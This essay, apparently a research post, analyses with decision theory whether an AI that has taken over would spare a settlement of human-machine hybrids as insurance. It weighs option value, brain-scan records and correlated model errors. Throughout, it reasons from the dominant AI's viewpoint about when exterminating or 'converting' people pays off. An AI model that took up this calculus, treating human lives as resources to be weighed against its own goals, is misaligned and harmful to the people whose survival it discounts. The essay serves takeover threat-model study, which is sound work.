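In the first two columns alone, the AI's worst result is 60 if it keeps hybrids and 0 if it converts them. Its largest regret is 1 if it keeps them and 60 if it converts them. An AI that knows nothing about the odds therefore keeps hybrids, whether it maximizes its worst result or minimizes its largest regret.

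By comparison, an AI that maximises expected value keeps the hybrids only if the probability of the danger is above 1 in 61, so it would convert them if the probability were one in a billion. The other two rules, applied directly to the table, do not depend on this probability, so they can favour keeping hybrids that use an excessive share of the AI's resources. Maxmin would favour keeping them even if they used 98 of the AI's 100 units whenever nothing went wrong, and minimax regret would favour keeping them if they used up to 60.

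### Adding the third column

The first two columns leave out any danger that hybrids might cause, such as a rival AI that they build in secret. Once the AI adds a column for this danger, the largest regret from keeping hybrids is 100 and the largest regret from converting them is still 60, so minimax regret now favours conversion. Maxmin gives a tie, since either choice could end in 0, but a difference of one paperclip would break it. The AI would keep hybrids if one paperclip survived the disaster that they cause, and convert them if one survived the disaster that they could have cured.

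Making hybrids better rescuers doesn't change the choice under minimax regret. If they could repair all the damage and bring the outcome in the second column back up to 99, the largest regret from converting them would be 99, still less than 100. Bonanno's version for less pessimistic agents, which also gives some weight to an action's smallest regret, makes no difference either, because each action is best in some column and so has a smallest regret of zero.

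The symmetry objection is that the AI can imagine an unknown danger that only hybrids would cause just as easily as one that only hybrids could remove. If the mere possibility of a danger they could remove is a reason to keep hybrids, the mere possibility of one they would cause is a reason to get rid of them.

Maxmin with a narrower set of probabilities can break the tie, but the answer then depends on the set. Suppose the AI thinks the chance of a curable danger is between 0 and 10%, and the chance of a danger from hybrids is between 0 and 1%. In the worst case, keeping hybrids is worth 94.1 and converting them is worth 90, so the AI keeps them. If the upper limit for danger from hybrids rises above about 5%, it converts them.

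Expected value shows how strongly the AI's beliefs would have to favour hybrids. Let p be the probability of a danger they can cure and h the probability of one they cause. Keeping them is better if

61p > 1 + 99h.

Even if the reserve used no resources, it would be worthwhile only if p were more than five-thirds of h, because hybrids recover only 60% of what a disaster would destroy and can lose all of it. The tiny amount of resources a reserve needs is a strong reply to the objection that rescue is unlikely, but it doesn't answer the symmetry objection, which concerns the balance between benefit and harm.

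### Cluelessness

Philosophers have the same difficulty with ordinary decisions. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes who meets whom that day and eventually which children are born. Those children's lives will matter far more than one safe crossing. These effects do not cancel out in practice. If each were equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others, their total would typically get further from zero as their number grew.

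But Greaves argues that in such cases a person has no more reason to think that helping will lead to a particular distant effect than to think that not helping will, so they should treat the two as equally likely. The unforeseeable effects then contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and the choice depends only on the foreseeable ones. If the AI were ignorant about hybrids in this way, it would convert them, because the unknown benefits and harms would cancel in expectation, leaving a small, certain gain in materials.

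Treating possibilities as equally likely also leads to contradictions, because the answer depends on how one divides them up. Greaves gives the example of a book drawn from a shelf. If the options are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if they are a list of colours, it is much less. In the table, dividing up one of the possibilities likewise changes which choice is better, even though nothing about the hybrids has changed. If each of the three columns has a probability of one third, keeping hybrids is worth 53 and converting them about 67. If the curable danger is divided into five kinds, such as a flawed successor or a hostile offshoot, and each of the seven resulting columns has a probability of one seventh, keeping hybrids is worth 57 and converting them about 29.

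Greaves thinks such contradictions do little harm in cases like the old lady's, but she describes another kind of case, complex cluelessness, in which the agent can't simply assign equal odds. The agent has definite reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. The AI's decision looks like such a case, because the same knowledge of its machines would help hybrids repair or sabotage them.

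Anthony DiGiovanni, whose argument Ben_West was answering, thinks an agent in this position should suspend judgment, because each newly discovered consideration that reverses a conclusion is evidence that there are more to find. But an AI that suspends judgment has no reason to prefer either course, and so no reason to keep the settlement.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that a person should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that some other god might reward disbelief. In a modern variant, Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you an astronomical sum by magic. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a sum large enough that handing over the wallet has positive expected value.

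Guarding against a one-in-10,000 fault is ordinary prudence. The case for a reserve becomes Pascalian when its defenders turn to dangers that nobody can describe and rely on the huge future at stake. Suppose the AI expects to make 10<sup>40</sup> paperclips and gives hybrids a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of saving them all. That chance is worth 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips. But if the chance that hybrids destroy them all is 1.1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, keeping hybrids loses 10<sup>19</sup> paperclips on average. Whether to keep hybrids then depends on a 10% difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a million.

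An AI could protect itself from Pascal's muggers by ignoring all chances below some threshold. It would then also ignore both of these chances, and it would convert the settlement because the gain from doing so is certain.

Turchin openly bases most of his message on Pascal-style reasoning and answers both objections. He argues that some of the relevant chances are not small, especially the chance that the AI is in a simulation. He also denies that the reasons for and against preserving people are symmetrical, because preserving them brings more benefit than risk and the AI can make the risk as low as it likes. He adds that an AI could later reverse a decision to spare people, but not a decision to exterminate them.

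The AI could make hybrids harmless by cutting them off from its machines and from any useful tools, but then they could hardly repair anything, which weakens the claim about lowering the risk. Restrictions help only if they reduce the danger from hybrids faster than they reduce the chance of a rescue. Turchin's list of reasons is also a poor guide to the overall balance, because he was looking for arguments for sparing people. Somebody who looked as hard for arguments against it would probably find more than are now in print.

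### Is the ignorance lopsided?

The symmetry objection fails if the AI has some evidence about whether the outcomes it hasn't foreseen would tend to be good or bad. Steele and Stefánsson think experience can provide this evidence. They add a column headed "??" to the decision table for whatever the agent suspects it has missed, and give that column a probability and a value like any other. In their example, a policymaker is considering spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. She might favour this in every case she can describe and still refuse, because the unforeseen results of major new technologies have often been bad.

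The paperclip maker could reason in the same way. Suppose it gives the "??" column a probability of 1%, and gains 1 by converting the hybrids in every other column. It should still keep them if conversion would be worse by more than 99 in the "??" column. If the gain is only one part in 10<sup>15</sup> of its output, the threshold falls to about one part in 10<sup>13</sup>, so even a tiny expected loss in the cases it can't describe would be enough reason to keep them.

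The AI cannot create that lean just by predicting that it will one day find a use for hybrids. Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent's present beliefs should match the beliefs it expects to have once it is aware of more. So if the AI expects to value hybrids more highly later, it should value them more highly now, and it needs a reason for that expectation.

Most unknown dangers will probably come from something other than hybrids, since most of the universe isn't hybrids. But this supports a reserve only if hybrids could cure enough of those dangers. If they could cure one in a thousand, and the table's other figures stayed the same, dangers from elsewhere would have to be more than 1,667 times as likely as dangers from hybrids to justify even a free reserve.

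Past surprises could also provide evidence if they showed that keeping different minds, species or methods around usually helped, but the record is mixed. In the 1920s, Australians released a foreign moth that wiped out the prickly pear, an invasive cactus that people had been fighting by hand. Steele and Stefánsson, who describe this case, note that other species brought in to control pests turned out worse. The cane toad, introduced in 1935 to eat beetles, became a pest itself.

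Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, is closer to the kind of example that defenders of the reserve need. The country could have relied on imported coal, and hydropower later proved valuable for a reason the decision-makers had not considered, coal's effect on the climate. But they built the plant for ordinary reasons and used it from the start, rather than keeping it idle in case it became useful.

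Other surprises favour neither side or count against the reserve. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) mentions that French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from patients. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The precaution caused a danger that nobody had thought of, and a reserve of hybrids could do the same. Americans later eradicated the disease there with a better theory of how it spread, which did not require a different kind of mind. The paper also lists syphilis among the unforeseen results of the voyages to the New World. In that case, contact with a long-separate population brought Europeans a new danger.

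The examples were chosen to show that surprises happen, so we can't use them to estimate how often diversity helps. They do suggest that surprises often follow when people do something new on a large scale, which is a reason to hesitate before any unprecedented act. For an AI that has already dismantled a planet, processing another million tons of material is routine, but destroying the last minds unlike its own might be unprecedented.

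Novelty is also a problem for hybrids in particular. Karni and Vierø compare an old drug, whose effects doctors know, with a new one that works better in tests but may have side effects that nobody has imagined. Suppose success is worth 100, failure is worth 0, and the old drug succeeds 60% of the time. The new drug succeeds 75% of the time, fails 15% of the time, and does something unforeseen in the remaining 10%. The new drug is the better choice if the patient values the unforeseen result at more than −150. Karni and Vierø call this value the utility of the unknown. It reflects whether a person fears the unknown or is excited by it, and their theory allows either.

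Hybrids are like the new drug, and ordinary people are like the old one. Hybrids may be much better at repairing the AI's machines, but the AI has far less evidence about what else they might do than it has about ordinary people, whose behavior has been recorded for thousands of years. An AI that feared the unknown enough to want a reserve might therefore prefer to fill it with ordinary people.

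## Does the AI lose something by acting irreversibly?

An AI that cannot tell whether hybrids will help or harm it can leave the settlement near Mars alone for now and decide when it knows more. It could still convert the settlement in a hundred years, but if it does so today and later finds a use for hybrids, it will have none left.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for forests and wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its expected net benefits, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible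 decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Such planners overlook option value, which is the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying a commitment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on cost-benefit analysis, calls it quasi-option value. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime.

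*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter by Miller and three co-authors (2023), applies the idea to humanity. They argue that an AI that plans to turn planet-sized masses into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so keeping people alive preserves its chance of discovering a reason to want them. Turchin had already made a similar point about reversibility, adding that an AI that kills people loses half of its possible courses of action. But that half might all be useless to the AI, so the number of options lost does not show how much value it loses.

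### A two-period example

Suppose converting the hybrids' resources now yields 1 unit of output, and converting them a century later yields 0.95 because the AI has gone without them in the meantime. Over that century, there is a 1% chance that the AI will learn of a use for hybrids worth 50 units. Otherwise, it will learn that they are worth nothing.

| What the AI does | Result if hybrids are useful (1%) | Result if they are not (99%) | Expected value |
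|---|---|---|---|
| Converts them now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps them for ever | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Waits, learns, then decides | 50 | 0.95 | 1.44 |

Waiting is the best of the three policies, even though the hybrids are, on average, worth only half as much as their materials. Keeping the hybrids forever is the worst.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula for a choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Applied to the settlement, it is

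option value = E[max(keep, convert)] − max(E[keep], E[convert]),

where "keep" and "convert" are the values of those two choices in the second period and E is the expected value. The first term is what the AI gets if it chooses after learning, which is 1.44. The second is what it gets if it delays but has to choose on present information, which is the larger of 0.5 and 0.95. The option value is therefore 0.49. Since the delay costs 0.05, waiting beats immediate conversion by 0.44. Option value can never be negative, because an AI that learns more can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway.

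Using averages in place of this formula is a mistake. Fisher remarks that the mistake may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made it.

The formula does not include risk aversion, so even a risk-neutral dominant AI has a reason to wait. Fisher distinguishes the formula from an older concept of option value, from 1971, which depends on risk aversion and can be negative.

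Fisher also shows that the formula is equivalent to one economists use for business investment, where the chance to build a factory resembles a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder can watch the share price before deciding whether to buy, but can use the option only once. Similarly, the AI can wait before deciding whether to convert the settlement, but can convert it only once.

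In the example, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that hybrids are useful is more than about 1 in 980. The AI also does not need to be sure that it would recognise their use. If it would mistake useful hybrids for useless ones nine times out of ten, waiting would be worth almost exactly as much as converting them at once. But if it expects to learn nothing, waiting yields only 0.95, and it should convert them immediately.

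The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anybody developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, examines the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, so waiting teaches the decision-maker nothing. This would apply to the AI if it could find out what hybrids are good for only by taking them apart, but even then it could take a few apart and leave the other 100,000 alone. It is more likely that acting irreversibly would cut off information, since the AI cannot watch how a society copes with a crisis once it has dissolved that society. If so, the case for waiting is stronger than in Arrow and Fisher's model.

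People seem to follow the same logic. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested Henry's prediction that people choose less irreversible positions when they expect more information before a later choice, and their results strongly supported it. For an AI that maximises expected value, the prediction can be derived mathematically, without an experiment.

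However, the AI can keep its options open without sparing everyone. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a counter-letter with the same title as the original, argues against preserving most of humanity but accepts that keeping a small, genetically viable population might be a sensible hedge against a future discovery. It compares people to three-toed sloths, a species we could conserve without keeping a billion of them. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 hybrids could grow into a full settlement again whenever the AI wanted one, using negligible resources. If the AI converts the other 98% of the habitat now, its expected value rises from 1.44 to about 1.50. Option value is therefore a reason to save a seed population, but it is a reason to save the rest only if they have knowledge or abilities that the seed population lacks.

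### Can the AI take back a decision to wait?

Waiting has lasting effects too, beginning with lost output, although Turchin describes sparing humanity as not acting. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The loss would be greater for an AI that cared much more about the near future than about the distant one. A commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, and that an AI which preferred other things to people would still rather have the galaxy. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI would overlook a loss because it is a small fraction of the total. It does not count against option value, because there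 the AI gets information in return for the galaxy. In the example, it gives up 0.05 for information worth 0.49.

Hybrids could also use the time to make themselves hard to remove. They might leave the solar system, copy themselves into the AI's own machines or build a rival to it. The AI could then no longer convert them at will, so sparing them would not be the reversible choice Turchin takes it to be.

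Even a very small risk of this kind can outweigh the gain from waiting. Suppose the AI's whole future is worth 10<sup>15</sup> on the scale where converting the tiny settlement yields 1. A chance of 5 in 10<sup>16</sup> that hybrids will ruin everything during the century is then enough to cancel the 0.44 advantage of waiting. But a use worth 50 is also tiny compared with the AI's whole future, and hybrids that could save that future would be worth vastly more, so the symmetry objection applies again. The AI must therefore still compare the good that hybrids might do with the harm. Option value lets it do so later, with more information, provided that hybrids stay under its control until then.

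### When the AI has finished learning

In 99% of cases, the AI in the example waits a century, finds no use for the hybrids and converts them. Waiting was still the right policy, but it only delayed the hybrids' deaths. The AI spares them only as long as it expects to learn something that could change its mind.

A reader of the 2023 letter raised this objection by replying as an AI that cares only about making squiggles, a variant of the paperclip maker. The AI accepts the argument from option value and says it will probably keep people in some form until it knows they are no help, because keeping them takes so few resources. But its top priority is working out its strategy, and it expects to become effectively capable of thinking of everything and then settle on the best plan. It warns people not to expect its present uncertainty to save them for long, unless keeping them really is better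 for squiggles for some more concrete reason.

How long the protection lasts depends on how the AI's chances of learning decline. Suppose that with each century of delay the AI loses 5% of what conversion would yield at that point, and that the chance of discovering a use for hybrids is 1% in the first century and halves in every century after that. The AI then waits four centuries before converting the hybrids, by which time the chance of a discovery in the coming century has fallen to 1 in 1,600. Even if the use would be worth 50 million instead of 50, the AI waits only about 2,200 years longer. If it waited forever, its chance of finding a use would be about 2%.

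Suppose instead that the chance of a discovery falls to a half, a third and then a quarter of its starting value in successive centuries. The AI then never converts the hybrids, because the chance shrinks so slowly that the AI always gains more than it loses by waiting another century. Both patterns start at 1% and halve after one century, so an observer could not tell them apart early on.

There are reasons to expect the slower decline for unknown risks. Thinking alone cannot give the AI facts it has never observed. The AI also keeps creating new unknowns, because every redesign of itself and every offshoot it sends to another star could fail in a new way. If the AI took literally Turchin's advice to wait for a complete model of the universe, it might wait forever, since light from most of the universe has not reached the solar system.

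But the AI can act before it knows everything, as long as it thinks further learning is unlikely to change its decision about hybrids. It could study 100,000 of them thoroughly in a century and conclude that they are unlikely to be what it is looking for, even if it still knew little about most of the universe. A geologist can likewise stop searching a hill for gold without understanding the whole planet. The century is a guess based on human research, and an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people might finish much sooner.

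Some dangers will also come without warning. If the paperclip maker waits a century, learns nothing alarming and converts the settlement, hybrids cannot help it when an unforeseen fault stops its factories a century later. An AI that takes such faults seriously has a reason to keep hybrids for as long as it can fail, even after it has stopped learning about them. This is the original hedge, and its expected value must justify it without counting option value. In the example it does not, because keeping hybrids for ever is worth only 0.5.

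### Records in place of living hybrids

Before converting the habitat, the AI could record enough about the hybrids to rebuild them. Turchin recommends this as a last resort under the heading "Kill us in reversible way". He asks an AI that must destroy humanity to freeze people's brains, or at least to scan them and keep the data almost forever. He adds that matter and computation will probably be easier to obtain in the remote future, when the AI could bring people back. This advice is hard to reconcile with his claim that extermination is irreversible by definition. If the AI can undo it, irreversibility is a reason to keep the records but not to spare the living hybrids.

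Records are also much smaller than settlements. Turchin estimates that a small group of people needs a space base of several thousand tons or less, while a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about humanity. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads would take about a trillionth.

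The 2023 letter anticipates this idea. It concedes that an AI could bring humanity back, but suggests that this would probably take a lot of resources and asks whether preserving people would really take more. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) extends the question to the Earth's whole living environment, which would be much harder to restore than a habitat. The counter-letter replies that nobody has offered any mathematics to show that rebuilding takes more resources than preserving.

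The two-period example can supply some. Let C be the cost of rebuilding the hybrids, in the same units as before. If the AI stores records and converts the habitat now, it gets 1 immediately. It rebuilds only in the 1% of cases where it discovers a use worth 50, so its expected value is

1 + 0.01 × (50 − C) = 1.5 − 0.01C.

This is more than the 1.44 from waiting if C is less than about 6. Destroying the hybrids would therefore be the better policy even if rebuilding them took almost six times what the AI gained by destroying them, because the AI would have to rebuild them only one time in a hundred. If it only has to return the materials and assemble them again, C might be about 1, which gives an expected value of 1.49.

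The AI then gains only 0.05 by acting instead of waiting, and two things could remove that gain. One is the resources needed to make the records, which the AI must spend in every case, including the 99% in which it never uses the records. If scanning 100,000 hybrids in enough detail takes resources worth more than 5% of their habitat's value as raw material, the AI should wait.

Hybrids rebuilt from records might also be less useful than the originals. Suppose they are equally useful with probability f and otherwise worthless. With C at 1, relying on records is better than waiting only if f is above about 90%. If the use that the AI might discover is worth 5,000 instead of 50, f has to be above 99.9%. The more valuable hybrids might be, the less reason the AI has to rely on imperfect copies, because it would be risking a large benefit to avoid a small delay.

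### What a record would miss

Nobody has rebuilt a person, let alone a society, from stored data, so there is no direct test of this. But we can describe what each kind of record would contain.

A genome takes the fewest resources to keep of any record, but it also contains the least information. The AI could use it to grow a human, but that person would start with no language, training or experience of working with machines. The AI might be the only one available to raise and teach the first generation. Those children would then learn its assumptions, and hybrids are useful as a hedge largely because they might not share those assumptions.

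A sufficiently detailed brain scan would include memories and skills, although nobody yet knows how much detail is sufficient. To restore a hybrid, the AI would also need a record of the machine half and of how the two halves had adapted to each other. An implant's software adapts to one person's neurons over years of use, and a new brain grown from the same genome would not match it. Software is much easier to copy exactly than a brain, however. An uploaded mind is already stored as data, so the AI could pause it, use its hardware for a thousand years and restart it with nothing missing. Because converting such a hybrid is already close to reversible, the argument from irreversibility protects uploaded minds hardly at all and protects hybrids with living brains best.

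A simulation would go further by running the whole society instead of storing its members. *AI Needs Us?* argues that no simulation could replace real people, because a map is never the territory. It cites Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. If human lives contain few regularities that would shorten a description, a complete description of a life might have to be as long as the life itself. The essay also gives an example from chaos theory, in which predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting its 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe.

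These points show that the AI could not predict exactly what a real society would do, but a hedge does not require exact prediction. A simulated settlement whose history diverged from the original's could be just as good at repairing factories. A long description would not prevent the simulation either, since the AI would have most of a solar system to store it in.

The essay's better argument is that the AI's model of people could contain errors that the AI would not notice. A coarse model may reproduce ordinary behaviour well but go wrong on rare events, which are what a reserve is for. The AI would need real people to check the model against. One commenter accepted this but concluded that the AI would no longer need people once it had successfully calibrated its simulations. It could, for example, rebuild a hundred hybrids from records while the originals were still alive, give both groups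 the same problems and convert the originals once it could find no difference. That would protect the originals until the tests were over. However, the tests could cover only problems that the AI had thought of, so they would be least informative about unforeseen emergencies, which matter most.

The AI faces the same difficulty in choosing what to record. Turchin notes that nobody knows which information will be critical for long-term survival, and so advises keeping all of it. Somebody archiving a workshop, for example, would save the manuals but might leave out the habit of tapping a gauge that sticks. Living hybrids carry such details whether or not anybody has recognised their importance.

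In principle, a perfect record of every brain, machine and tool in the habitat would include the habit of tapping the gauge, because a society has no knowledge outside its physical parts. But the record could not include anything the society had yet to do. Over five centuries, living hybrids would meet new problems, invent methods and perhaps forget some old ones. A simulation detailed enough to keep inventing as they would is itself a society of uploads. An AI that ran one would have moved its reserve into a computer, where the reserve would use fewer resources and depend entirely on the AI's hardware.

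Rebuilt hybrids might also be less willing to help. Miller and his co-authors warn that people whom an AI had killed and brought back would be much less inclined to trust it. The hedge only works if hybrids choose to restart the AI's factories. The AI could hide what it had done or edit their memories, but then it would be depending on people who had false beliefs about the system they were supposed to repair.

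The greatest weakness of records is that the AI needs working machinery to rebuild hybrids from them. It can do this while its factories are running, but if it needs hybrids because the factories have stopped, nobody can turn the stored data back into people. The AI could build a separate machine to revive them automatically, but whatever disabled its other machines might disable that one too. In the example, with C at 1, keeping records is worse than waiting if there is more than about a 10% chance that rebuilding fails when the AI needs it. For an AI worried about its own breakdown, the chance of failure could be far higher.

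## Would human–machine hybrids survive and solve what the AI cannot?

If all of an AI's machines have stopped, it cannot rebuild anyone from records. Living hybrids avoid this problem only if they still work when the AI does not, so how often they fail matters less than whether they fail at the same times as the AI. The survivors must also be able to repair what has broken.

### When backups fail together

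Suppose the paperclip maker has two backup control systems, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both systems fail at once 0.01% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of each system's failures are common-cause failures, which come from something both systems share, such as a power line or a faulty piece of code. The shared cause alone disables both systems 0.1% of the time, and failures from separate causes bring the total to about 0.11%, almost eleven times the rate for independent failures. A third backup of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

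The second backup is still worth having. When one system has failed, the other is also down about 11% of the time instead of 1%, so it still works about 89% of the time.

In the earlier model of the reserve, r is the best chance that hybrids could restore a failed AI. It equals the probability that hybrids still work after the AI has failed, multiplied by the probability that working hybrids can repair it. Weaknesses that hybrids share with the AI lower the first probability, and if hybrids shared all of the AI's weaknesses, r would be zero.

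The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two AI systems that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, both accept it with probability

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ·√[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)·p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)],

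where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both systems are wrong together 0.5% of the time if ρ is zero, and 5% of the time if the weaker system repeats every mistake of the better one. The weaker system therefore exposes anything from 90% of the better one's mistakes to none of them, although neither error rate has changed.

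### Programs written apart

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate people would fail independently. A computer would run all the versions side by side and accept the majority's answer. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to determine whether radar reflections justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

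In a million further tests, six programs never failed and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined turned up at both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them. The two researchers suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others.

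Their figures also show how much protection was left. The 27 programs failed about 19,000 times in all, and roughly 80% of those failures came on tests that every other program got right. (One bad program produced half of the total, so the usual figure for a good program may be lower.)

Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. More than one program failed on 429 of the million further tests, compared with the 115 expected. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They used the circle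 that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification required.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while voting groups of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. A vote among three programs removes every mistake except those that two or more of them share.

Whether hybrids can solve a problem that the AI cannot depends on why the AI failed. If the problem is hard for any mind, hybrids will probably fail too, however unlike the AI they are. They have a better chance if the AI failed because of something peculiar to how it is built.

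The AI would have trouble measuring this in advance. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance may not occur in a billion trials, and two such events are much less likely to coincide during those trials. The AI would therefore have to estimate r mostly from what it knows about how hybrids are made.

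### Insurance in nature

Ecologists have a version of the hedging argument. In 1999 Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed the insurance hypothesis, which holds that a mixture of species keeps an ecosystem productive in a changing environment because different species do well in different conditions. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* explains that species that seem redundant can increase when conditions favour them and make up for the decline of a dominant species. This is closer to the hybrids' position than the software experiments are, because the minor species contribute little until the dominant one declines.

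Yachi and Loreau predicted both steadier output and higher average output. An AI with linear utility would care only about the average. Grassland experiments have found steadier growth in mixed plots, but the evidence for a higher average is weaker. In *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* (2012), Bouvier, Venail and colleagues called the empirical support for ecological insurance as a whole scarce and controversial.

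Evolution also produces hedges within a single species, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. Many desert plants make some seeds that sprout at the first rain and others that stay dormant for years. Suppose that half of all years are wet, that a sprouted seed leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and that dormant seeds always survive. If every seed sprouts, the population multiplies by an average of 2 a year, but the first dry year wipes it out. If half of the seeds stay dormant, the population multiplies by 2.5 in a wet year and by 0.5 in a dry one. The average is only 1.5, but the population grows by about 12% a year over the long run.

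The plant hedges like a gambler who follows the Kelly rule, and a linear AI would reject that strategy because it lowers the average. For such an AI to keep hybrids, they would have to raise its average by rescuing it. Two other differences weaken the comparison. Natural selection can favour dormancy only because droughts recur, so the seeds protect against a familiar danger. And a dormant seed that sprouts continues its parent's line, whereas surviving hybrids might not want to make paperclips.

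### Do different AIs make the same mistakes?

If the dominant AI is a coalition, its members might already protect one another, but measurements of language models suggest that this protection can be much weaker than the number of members implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among the models that failed.

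Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. If k voters have errors with an average correlation φ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent voters. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

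Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that all of them fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and on 5.2% of them every model was wrong. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to a common factor that affects all the models and that comparing pairs cannot reveal. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it matters here because the AI most needs a reserve when all its parts have failed. People wrote those problems and their solutions, so unless the answer key was wrong, the models all failed at something people could do.

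Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. Most of the reductions were small. The largest, 4.3 per 100 questions, was on a very hard test where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' internal activations. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that rate rose slightly. This is because, in their formula, the joint error depends on each system's own error rate as well as on ρ, so a very different partner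 helps little if it is often wrong.

These results give a coalition of similar AIs a reason to look beyond its own members, but they help the case for hybrids only if human minds fail differently. Some evidence suggests they do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies for forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Human annotators in Kohli's tests also had more effective votes than the models, at 4.0 to 5.8 depending on the dataset. But the correct answer in those tests is whatever most of 100 people chose, so an error that most people share would count as correct.

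The usefulness of a hedge depends on how human errors correlate with the AI's, and people who differ from one another may still share biases with a machine. Spiro found that before the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasters made errors in much the same subject areas as the models do, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five areas. Spiro concludes that the models probably inherited human biases from their training data. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but this is hard to interpret with so few areas.

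### Restarting the machines

An AI could keep hybrids to restart it after it has stopped, or to notice its mistakes while it is still running.

The hybrid caretakers in A. Nobody's essay would make repairs after a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse. The essay argues that such an event might defeat shielding, backups and self-repairing robots all at once, whereas people heal from injuries, look after themselves and learn from experience without being reprogrammed. As a small precedent, a solar storm shut down Quebec's power grid in March 1989, and workers restored most of the supply in about nine hours. But they had undamaged trucks, telephones and spare parts, which caretakers might lack after a disaster that had stopped all of the AI's machines.

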